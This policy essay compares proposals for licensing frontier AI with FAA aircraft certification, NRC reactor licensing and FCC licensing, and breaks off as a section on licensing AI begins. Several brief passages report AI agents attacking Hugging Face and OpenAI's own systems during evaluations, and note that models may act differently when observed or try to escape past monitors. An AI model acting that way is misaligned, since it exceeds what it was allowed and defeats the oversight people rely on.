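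Software does not fit into a fault tree in this way because it does not wear out. A mistake in the code produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so engineers have no failure rate to multiply. The industry's standard, DO-178C, instead requires companies to write and check software more carefully the more harm it could do. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software must meet 26.

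At Level A, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and test every condition in every decision to show that it can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program reverses the engines' thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that the program won't reverse the thrust if either condition alone is unmet. The FAA treats this work as evidence of care and infers from it that dangerous mistakes are unlikely. Developers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements in the same way, because it comes from billions of numbers set during training. The FAA has a separate roadmap for AI in aircraft.

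### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that earlier legislation would probably have missed the most important risks. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models posed real dangers to cybersecurity. He now thought the best analogy was to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted mandatory testing, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

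The obligations in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). The developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expected that a threshold based on capabilities might later replace the compute threshold.

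Developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement.

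Anthropic admitted that a mature profession of evaluators does not exist yet, and that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. A government agency might eventually do the work itself.

Anthropic proposed several options for letting an agency block a model. The agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Amodei told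 ABC News, in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), that he wanted the government to have this power "in a narrow way". The proposal still went further than OpenAI's plan of eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

Anthropic's proposed framework is closer to an airworthiness directive than to a type certificate. Boeing cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer could release a new model once it had done its tests and published its documents, and the agency would have to find grounds to stop it. If the agency may not use its own judgement, its power would be weaker even than the FAA's power to issue directives, since the FAA grounds aircraft on the judgement of its own engineers.

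### The draft bill

The difference grew in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

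Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to halt a model, and the court could do so for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would therefore have no equivalent of the special conditions that the FAA writes when its existing rules don't adequately cover a design.

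Aviation law, unlike Anthropic's draft bill, puts the burden on the company. An emergency directive takes effect immediately, and a company that objects can then go to court, which accepts the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the draft's procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, so the draft departs from the FAA model on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply and argues that such procedures suit ordinary dangers, but that when a mistake can't be undone, the government should take the model down before any dispute is settled.

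Cimino argued in defence that the power to halt a model is substantial and that somebody could abuse it. That worry is reasonable. Even Hashim, who thought the draft indefensible, described Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. The FAA can ground a fleet overnight without much suspicion of favouritism partly because it can point to published standards. An AI agency would have few standards at first, which strengthens the case for judicial review. But that does not explain why the draft would have stopped the agency from writing any. Cimino accepted that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, and promised to revise the passages that would override state laws.

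### What changed in November

Amodei (2026) had already asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. His precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, keeps mandatory testing and goes well beyond the June proposal. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he now wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The tests would cover other major national security risks as well as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could use a defined administrative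 process to block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensed testers and an administrative process address two of the main complaints about the October draft. The power over training has no counterpart at the FAA, which does not stop Boeing from designing an aeroplane or building a prototype. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the result as close to a licence to train. In June, Amodei had written that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules. He was asking for some stricter rules less than six months later.

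### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Newcomer). On this view, certification would mean the government choosing today's leading companies as winners. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, made a similar charge in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026), though he conceded that it was hard to prove. Marcus warned the Senate in 2023 about rules that only the largest companies could follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as already equipped for a complex certification process.

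The thresholds address much of this. A start-up or a university could train a model above the compute threshold and still have no obligations, because it would not meet the revenue or spending test. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. Fortune made the broader point, in a headline about Sacks, that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one of them, although Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. That concentration is due more to engineering costs than to certification.

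The charge is stronger for large developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied. A power to reverse releases would therefore suit Anthropic's business better than theirs. It might still be a good rule, because a dangerous model is a greater risk when nobody can recall it.

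Amodei's motives are hard to establish, and his critics disagree about them. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants heavy rules to burden its competitors, while the safety advocates who attacked the October draft thought it wanted light ones to protect itself. The company has since accepted some setbacks that no law required. Stanton reports that it delayed training its next model from November to January. But neither Anthropic's motives nor its profit determines whether a rule is worth having, and the October draft was weak.

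### The 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

Evaluators paid by an AI developer would be in a position already familiar in aircraft certification. The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of every design, so it delegates, letting private individuals make findings on its behalf. Since 2009, a unit inside Boeing has done this under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, all on Boeing's payroll, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. The case for delegation is that a company's engineers know the design best and that airline travel became very safe under this system.

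The MAX was an update of an airliner from the 1960s, and Boeing certified it by amending the old type certificate. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from the previous version without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. But the new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

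MCAS was originally meant to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and it could act repeatedly. By then the FAA had handed approval of the system's safety assessment to Boeing's own unit.

Boeing's staff rated a malfunction of MCAS in normal flight as less than catastrophic because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor, because the rules did not allow a single fault to be catastrophic.

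The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing the stronger version of MCAS to the FAA. Some of the agency's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

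On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day. The United States waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft after the first crash and enough evidence to justify doing so.

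The MAX returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares two sensors and lets the pilots override it. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The agency approves the people appointed to units like Boeing's, and must review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features. The act also penalises managers who interfere with the unit's work. Congress kept delegation, and in 2025 the FAA gave back some of the authority it had taken from Boeing, letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for some of its new aircraft again.

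People at Boeing knew what MCAS could do, so lack of expertise does not explain the failure. The information did not reach anyone who had both the power to stop the aircraft and no interest in selling it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents from the Boeing unit said they had felt undue pressure. Anthropic's June framework improves on the FAA's old arrangement because evaluators would work for someone other than the developer and could publish their concerns. The October draft was worse than the FAA's arrangement because evaluators could certify themselves, whereas Boeing's unit needed the FAA's authorisation. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

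Boeing also made MCAS dangerous by changing it after the original assessment. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that changed its model would have to provide new documentation only if the model was "materially more capable" or had materially weaker safeguards. The company would make that judgement first, much as Boeing did.

### Where the analogy fails

An airliner has a stated function, to carry people between airports, so everyone can recognise a failure. A general-purpose model may help to make a weapon by doing exactly what a user asks. A fault tree that traced broken parts would miss this because no part has broken.

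Aircraft engineers can also rely on known physics. A wing must withstand 150 per cent of the greatest load expected in service, and in 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154 per cent. Engineers can learn a great deal about every other 777 from that one test because the same metal bends in the same way. Nobody has a theory that predicts how an AI model will answer a question from its answers to 1,000 others.

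The type certificate also limits the aircraft to a range of speeds, weights and altitudes, called its operating envelope. The company has to show that the aircraft is safe inside the envelope, and the crew has to keep it there. By contrast, users can ask an AI model for anything, and AI agents can go beyond what anyone asked. Amodei described an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although their task had nothing to do with it.

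The calculation behind the FAA's one-in-a-billion target is the hardest part of aircraft certification to apply to AI. Multiplying small probabilities works only when failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so if a developer uses one copy to monitor another, both may fail together. The target also assumes that dangerous conditions arise by chance, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will search for the one request in a billion that gets through its safeguards, and can try as often as the developer allows.

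Finally, aviation's standards draw on decades of accidents. Congress created the FAA's forerunner in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and much of the rulebook was also written in response to accidents. AI has no such record. Amodei doubts that anyone can list the right safety requirements in advance. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, he wrote that under a fixed set of requirements, companies can easily spend 95 per cent of their effort on things that matter little, while some of the biggest risks are left out. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes a certification basis for a frontier model. He proposes, as Altman did in 2023, requiring tests for a few named dangers.

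A government could copy other parts of the aviation system for AI, because they don't depend on physics or an envelope. It could order every company that runs a flawed model to fix it by a certain date, and it could create an independent board to investigate AI incidents and criticise the regulator. The private research group METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but unlike the NTSB, it has no legal power to demand evidence. The NTSB also publishes its findings, so Airbus could read what went wrong with Boeing's batteries. Anthropic proposes that developers report such incidents to an agency, but it would exempt the reports from public records laws.

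## Reactor licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A company building a nuclear reactor needs the NRC's permission before it builds the parts that matter for safety, and usually needs permission again before it loads the fuel. The NRC then supervises the plant until the owner has dismantled it. Boeing, by contrast, may build a prototype airliner before the FAA certifies the design.

### One reactor, two permissions

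TerraPower is building a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, that will be cooled by liquid sodium instead of the water used in every commercial reactor now running in the United States. In March 2024 the company applied for a construction permit, the first step in the older of the NRC's two licensing processes. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), every American power reactor was licensed this way except the two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia.

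At this stage the NRC's staff examine the site most closely, including the risk of earthquakes and floods. They need only a general description of the reactor, because the company is still working out the details. Opponents can challenge the staff's conclusions before a panel of administrative judges, then before the commissioners, and sometimes in a federal appeals court.

The commissioners granted TerraPower a construction permit early in 2026, which allows the company to build the reactor but not to load fuel. Before it can load fuel, it must finish the design and obtain an operating licence, and its application must include a full analysis of the plant's safety. The licence can run for 40 years and sets conditions, such as which backup pumps must work and how soon the operators must shut the reactor down if one fails. The operators also need their own licences.

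A construction permit does not guarantee an operating licence. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because it doubted the quality of the construction and the records. The owners estimated that the plant was 97 per cent complete, but they converted it to burn coal instead.

In the late 1980s the NRC created a second route, partly to spare companies that kind of surprise. A combined licence authorises both construction and operation. It lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC checks that the plant has passed them before anyone loads fuel. A designer can also have a reactor design certified before anyone orders the reactor. Later applicants can cite the certification, so the NRC reviews the design once even if companies build it in ten places.

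The drawback is that the design freezes early. At Vogtle, the builders discovered during construction that the design needed significant changes, and the National Academies cite this as one reason the project ran so late and so far over budget.

The older, two-step route looks like the better fit for AI. Under a combined licence, a developer and a regulator would have to agree before training on the tests the finished model must pass. Microsoft admitted in 2023 that larger models had shown abilities it had not predicted, and nobody can write tests for such abilities in advance. With two decisions, the regulator could review the computing site and the security plan first and the model afterwards. But the second decision would come after the developer had spent heavily on training, and few regulators would find it easy to refuse a licence then.

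### The safety case and its layers

The applicant has to give the NRC "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, and the agency can refuse a license without proving that the plant is dangerous. Engineers call the applicant's argument and evidence a safety case. TerraPower's safety case has to address the sodium that cools its reactor. The sodium stays close to atmospheric pressure, so a pipe would burst less violently than in a water-cooled reactor. But sodium reacts with air and water, and earlier sodium-cooled reactors had leaks and fires.

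Part of the case covers design-basis accidents, a defined set that the plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. Because the list may be incomplete, the NRC also expects defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on only one. In a water-cooled reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets sit in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, which is inside a thick concrete building. The plant also has backup cooling systems, and there are plans to evacuate nearby residents if everything else fails.

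The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested these layers in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The pellets and tubes failed, but the vessel and the concrete building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

Like reactor designers, AI developers use layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output, watch for suspicious behaviour and restrict its internet access. But a model may behave differently when it is being observed, a problem engineers don't face when they inspect a reactor's concrete wall.

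### The arithmetic of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely these layers are to fail. A reactor study uses fault trees, as aircraft engineers do, to work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and it also works forwards from a first failure through each safeguard that might stop it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. Its backup generators fail to start in one such event out of 1,000. The batteries then keep the cooling going for some hours, and in one case out of ten nobody restores power before they run down. The yearly chance of core damage by this chain is:

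1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

If the concrete building fails in one of every ten such accidents, the chance of a large radiation release by this route is one in 2 million per year.

In a second chain, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, so this chain damages the core once in 100,000 years. Together, the two chains give a risk of 3/200,000 a year, or about once in 67,000 years. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 a year, so the plant would meet it if these were its only dangers. The owner can also use the sum to decide where to spend money. Halving the failure rate of the pumps would reduce the total risk by a third, while halving that of the generators would reduce it by a sixth.

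Probabilistic risk assessment became part of nuclear regulation in 1975 with the *Reactor Safety Study*. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, the study estimated the chance of a damaged core, then of a release of radiation, and finally of illness and death. It relied on uncertain data and overlooked some causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. The NRC distanced itself from the study in January 1979. Two months later, a small leak and human error combined to cause the Three Mile Island accident, the sort of accident the study had identified as a serious danger. The agency returned to the method and now uses it to tighten or relax older, more prescriptive rules.

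The calculation for the power cut, like the one for an airliner's hydraulics, is wrong if it ignores the chance that a single event defeats several safeguards. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators. Reactor engineers can at least estimate how often large earthquakes happen. A similar calculation for an AI model might need the probabilities that the model attempts to escape, that the monitor misses the attempt, and that the network controls fail, and nearly all of these would be guesses.

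### Inspectors who stay

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and each operating site normally has at least two. They have an office on site and can enter almost any part of the plant without warning. They visit the control room, watch maintenance work and read the company's records of problems. The agency rotates them between plants so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. They report to a regional office that can send in specialists, and the agency can order a reactor to shut down. The inspectors do not run the plant or approve its daily decisions.

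The NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressurised water. The owner had given the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections, and later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. But NRC staff had suspected a problem and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001. Managers let it run into February 2002 instead. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

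Inspectors inside an AI company would likewise rely largely on what the company chose to record and would need superiors willing to stop an expensive project on incomplete evidence.

### Danger before release

The FDA and the FAA make their main decision shortly before a product reaches the public, although drug trials also need permission. People who cite the NRC usually think this is too late for AI. A model could be stolen before its release. Companies also use their best models internally, including to write code and run experiments for the next model, and they may do so long before any customer sees them.

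A model can do damage during safety testing, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations, and they also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. A regulator that reviewed models only when a developer applied to release them would not yet have reviewed these. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal use among the gaps in regulation.

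A half-built reactor cannot melt down, because it contains no fuel. The NRC reviews the plan before construction mainly because a mistake is cheaper to correct on paper. A half-trained model, however, may already have dangerous abilities, so an AI regulator would need checks during training as well as before and after it. There is a partial precedent in how new reactors start up, since the NRC has often limited a new plant to 5 per cent of full power while the operators test it. A regulator could similarly let a developer use a new model in an isolated network for a few weeks before the whole company had access.

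### Four versions for AI

Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the AI Now report, made the comparison in a 2023 *Time* article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. She was sceptical of predictions that AI would cause human extinction, and her argument was partly a challenge to the heads of AI companies. If they likened their products to nuclear technology, they should accept the obligations that go with it. A nuclear operator must justify its plant to a regulator and keep to the conditions of its licence.

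The campaign group ControlAI, which believes that advanced AI could cause extinction, proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need the first to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing the risks and shutting the system down. Data centres above a certain speed would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. A company building an application on a licensed model would need the third, and would have to declare the application's purpose. An application similar to one already licensed would get automatic approval.

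ControlAI's proposal is closer to reactor licensing than to drug approval because it would require permission before training and licensed sites. It never mentions the NRC, though it cites the Securities and Exchange Commission on appointing commissioners and the FDA on charging fees. It also goes further than reactor licensing, since the regulator would enforce a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The NRC decides whether a particular reactor is safe enough and has no list of prohibited reactors.

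A third approach adopts the resident inspector but leaves out most of the licensing. The legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for supervision of AI companies, in which officials can demand almost any internal information and have broad discretion about what to investigate. In 2026 supporters argued for continuous supervision by a permanent team assigned to each company. They argued that periodic inspections leave too much time for problems to develop between visits, and that a firm can learn to meet fixed reporting requirements while ignoring their purpose. An official who follows one company for years can ask why a manager felt comfortable with a decision.

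These supporters consider banking a better guide than nuclear power. Being on site matters at a reactor because so much of the danger is physical, but an AI supervisor could work mostly off site, as British bank supervisors do, and visit for the most sensitive tests. The cost also seems manageable, because the United States has 54 nuclear power plants but, by the supporters' count, only three to six companies working at the AI frontier. They concede that supervision makes regulatory capture more likely, since officials have a lot of discretion and work daily with people who could later hire them.

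The newest of the four, the unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), proposes sorting models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities this way, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Government standards experts, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the AI levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

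Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check safeguards as the companies built the models. The framework gives bank and nuclear supervision as precedents, along with the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in weapons factories. Examiners would look only at national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

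Having the government set the levels would be a change. In 2023 Anthropic adopted safety levels loosely based on the biosafety ones, but it wrote them itself and decided which level each model had reached. The weak point is measurement, because an AI examiner would have to rely on capability evaluations, whereas the Energy Department can categorize a facility largely by weighing the radioactive material inside. The NRC's inspectors matter because a plant cannot legally operate without the agency's permission. The framework proposes no licence, and it does not specify whether an examiner who finds the safeguards inadequate could halt a training run.

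In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators on site at AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it and one other bill above all earlier AI bills.

### The reactors nobody built

Critics of using nuclear licensing as a template for AI regulation point first to how few reactors the United States has built under it. According to a 2025 executive order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle.

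The National Academies estimate that a reactor licence costs an applicant many tens of millions of dollars in NRC fees and many hundreds of millions for its own tests, analyses and paperwork. A company can spend all that before learning that the agency dislikes some feature of the design. In 2022 the NRC stopped reviewing an application from Oklo, a reactor company, saying that Oklo had not answered its questions adequately. Sam Altman was Oklo's chairman when he told the Senate in 2023 that nuclear licensing was a great analogy for AI regulation.

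But licensing explains only part of the long gap. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the 1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made construction loans expensive. The two causes are easier to separate in the later case of NuScale, which designs small reactors. It spent about $500 million getting a design through the NRC and won certification in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its customers cancelled their first plant, in Idaho, because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

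The reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. When the United States did not build reactors, it burned more coal and gas, and the pollution killed people, much as delays to good drugs did. How much a similar delay would matter for AI depends on what one expects the next model to do. ControlAI wants some systems never to exist, so it would consider a process that approves very few of them to be working as intended.

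### Fixed sites and copied weights

Unlike a frontier model, a reactor stays where its owner builds it and works in ways physicists understand. Even so, the NRC's detailed rules fit only water-cooled reactors, and the National Academies warn that writing a separate set for each new technology would be a huge undertaking. In 2019 Congress gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write rules that could cover any type of reactor, but AI developers change their methods much faster than that.

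The harder problem is that a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied and sent to another country over the internet. Its weights, the numbers that make it up, fit on a few hard drives, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it did. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, a licence for the original data centre no longer controls who uses the model.

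Supporters answer, as Microsoft did in 2023, that large data centres are hard to hide, so a regulator could license and inspect them much as the NRC does reactors. ControlAI's second licence would apply this approach to any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. That figure is very low, since a site would reach it with around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor of 2023 that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, those 100 chips would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform the 10^25 operations that are ControlAI's threshold for a training licence.

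The regulator ControlAI proposes would have to license many facilities that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A higher licensing threshold would bring the number of licensed sites closer to the number of nuclear plants, but it would also make it easier for a developer to split a training run between several unlicensed sites. Data centres are good places to control training, but licensing them would be much less straightforward than licensing reactors.

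Data centers are poor places to control what happens after a model's weights leak. This partly supports using the NRC as a template, because a regulator that cannot recall a model has more reason to impose security rules before the model exists. It can require guarded buildings, limits on who may copy the weights, and a plan for shutting down. But the NRC can return to a reactor decades later and find it in the same place, while an AI regulator cannot count on finding a model only where it was licensed.

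### New orders for the NRC

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power that aimed to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. One told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. Another told the Energy Department to authorise test reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing process. The NRC also had to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested.

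The order on the NRC also directed the agency to reconsider how it assesses the risk from radiation. The agency has assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no dose small enough to be harmless. Suppose a million people each receive one millisievert, about a third of what an American gets from natural sources in a year. A common estimate puts the risk of a fatal cancer at 5 per cent per 1,000 millisieverts, so under the agency's assumption there would be 50 extra deaths. If there were a safe threshold above one millisievert, there would be none. No study could detect 50 extra deaths, because roughly 200,000 of those million people will die of cancer anyway.

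Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is discarding this assumption, and the related principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, without a well-tested replacement. They blame much of the pressure on the AI industry's demand for electricity, and point out that AI companies have invested in the firms that would supply their reactors. They also fear that a less independent regulator will weigh costs and benefits to suit the politics of the day. The order's supporters can reply that harm from the smallest doses is unproven. It has not been ruled out either, so someone has to decide how much unproven risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis, held that such a decision always involves public values as well as science.

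Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise the use of language models to draft licensing documents. They argue that engineers come to understand why a plant is safe by writing its safety case, so a company that skips this work may end up with a persuasive document and little understanding. The same argument would apply equally to an AI developer's safety case.

The orders left the Atomic Energy Act in place. A commercial power reactor still needs a licence, and the NRC must still find that it gives the public adequate protection. But a president could press the agency to change its rules under the Act, including how it measures harm and how long it takes. A president could do the same with the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, because federal agencies would write them. For an AI standard to survive a change of president, Congress would have to put more of it into the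 law itself, which would also make it harder to update.

TerraPower's permit is the best evidence so far of how the NRC works under the new pressure. The staff finished their safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of their original schedule. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the design, accused the agency of rushing to meet the president's timetable. The pressure for speed predates the president's orders, though, since Congress passed a bipartisan law in 2024 directing the NRC to license reactors more efficiently.

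A single permit cannot show whether the NRC's quick review of TerraPower's reactor was careless or merely efficient. The agency did complete a safety evaluation of an unfamiliar kind of reactor, and the commissioners voted on it. They have yet to decide whether TerraPower may load the fuel, and the company will have built most of the plant by the time they do.

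## Spectrum licences and device approval at the Federal Communications Commission

Most FCC licences keep radio users from interfering with one another, whereas a reactor licence protects the public from the plant. The FCC also approves devices that emit radio signals, and it is a standing commission with a mandate to regulate communications in the public interest. Someone who asks for an FCC for AI may mean a licence to use something scarce, a technical test for products, or a permanent expert body with broad powers, and each would lead to a very different law.

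### Why radio needs licences

Two stations on the same frequency in the same town can make each other unlistenable. American FM rules are designed so that a listener receives her own station about 100 times as strongly as any other on its frequency. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so if she lives 10 kilometres from her station, a second station of equal power has to be at least 100 kilometres from her. Hills and the curve of the Earth shorten this distance in practice. The FM band has only 100 channels, and stations on neighbouring channels interfere too, so a large city soon runs out of usable channels.

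Congress first required radio licences in 1912, after the Titanic sank. In 1926 a court held that the Commerce Secretary could not make a station keep to its assigned frequency, and about 200 new stations began broadcasting within months. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to assign frequencies and power levels, and the FCC took over in 1934. The FCC had to judge applicants by the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which gave it broad discretion.

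For decades the FCC mostly chose between rival applicants for a licence at hearings. Mark Jamison's *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* describes this process as inefficient and politically driven. Since 1994 the agency has auctioned many licences, mainly for mobile phone services. Bidders first show that they are legally and financially qualified and pay a deposit. The winners receive their licences only after a fuller review and final payment. An auction of frequencies suited to 5G phones, which ended in 2021, raised about $81 billion.

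A broadcast licence lasts eight years. The FCC must renew it if the station has served the public interest and has not seriously broken the rules. Since 1996 the agency has not been allowed to consider whether another applicant would do better. It rarely refuses renewal, so a licence is close to permanent.

The FCC can fine a licence holder or, in serious cases, revoke the licence. To find people who broadcast without one, it sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment. A 2020 law raised the maximum fine for pirate radio to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total. The agency also warns landlords whose buildings house the transmitters.

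### Approving the device

People don't need a licence to use a Wi-Fi router because the FCC regulates the device instead of licensing the user. Its rules also limit stray signals from household electronics. At the lower radio frequencies, for example, the stray signal three metres from a home computer may not exceed 100 microvolts per metre. Manufacturers may choose how to meet the limit, whether with metal shielding, a slower circuit or a different layout.

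If a product contains a radio transmitter, an accredited laboratory usually measures its signals and a private certification body approves it on the FCC's behalf. For many simpler electronics, the manufacturer arranges the tests and declares that the product complies. The FCC can also test products already on sale.

Some devices cannot get approval at all. Jammers, for example, are illegal to sell to the American public because they are designed to interfere with radio signals. The FCC has also used its approval power for reasons unrelated to interference. In 2022 it stopped authorising new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds.

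### Wheeler's case against licensing AI

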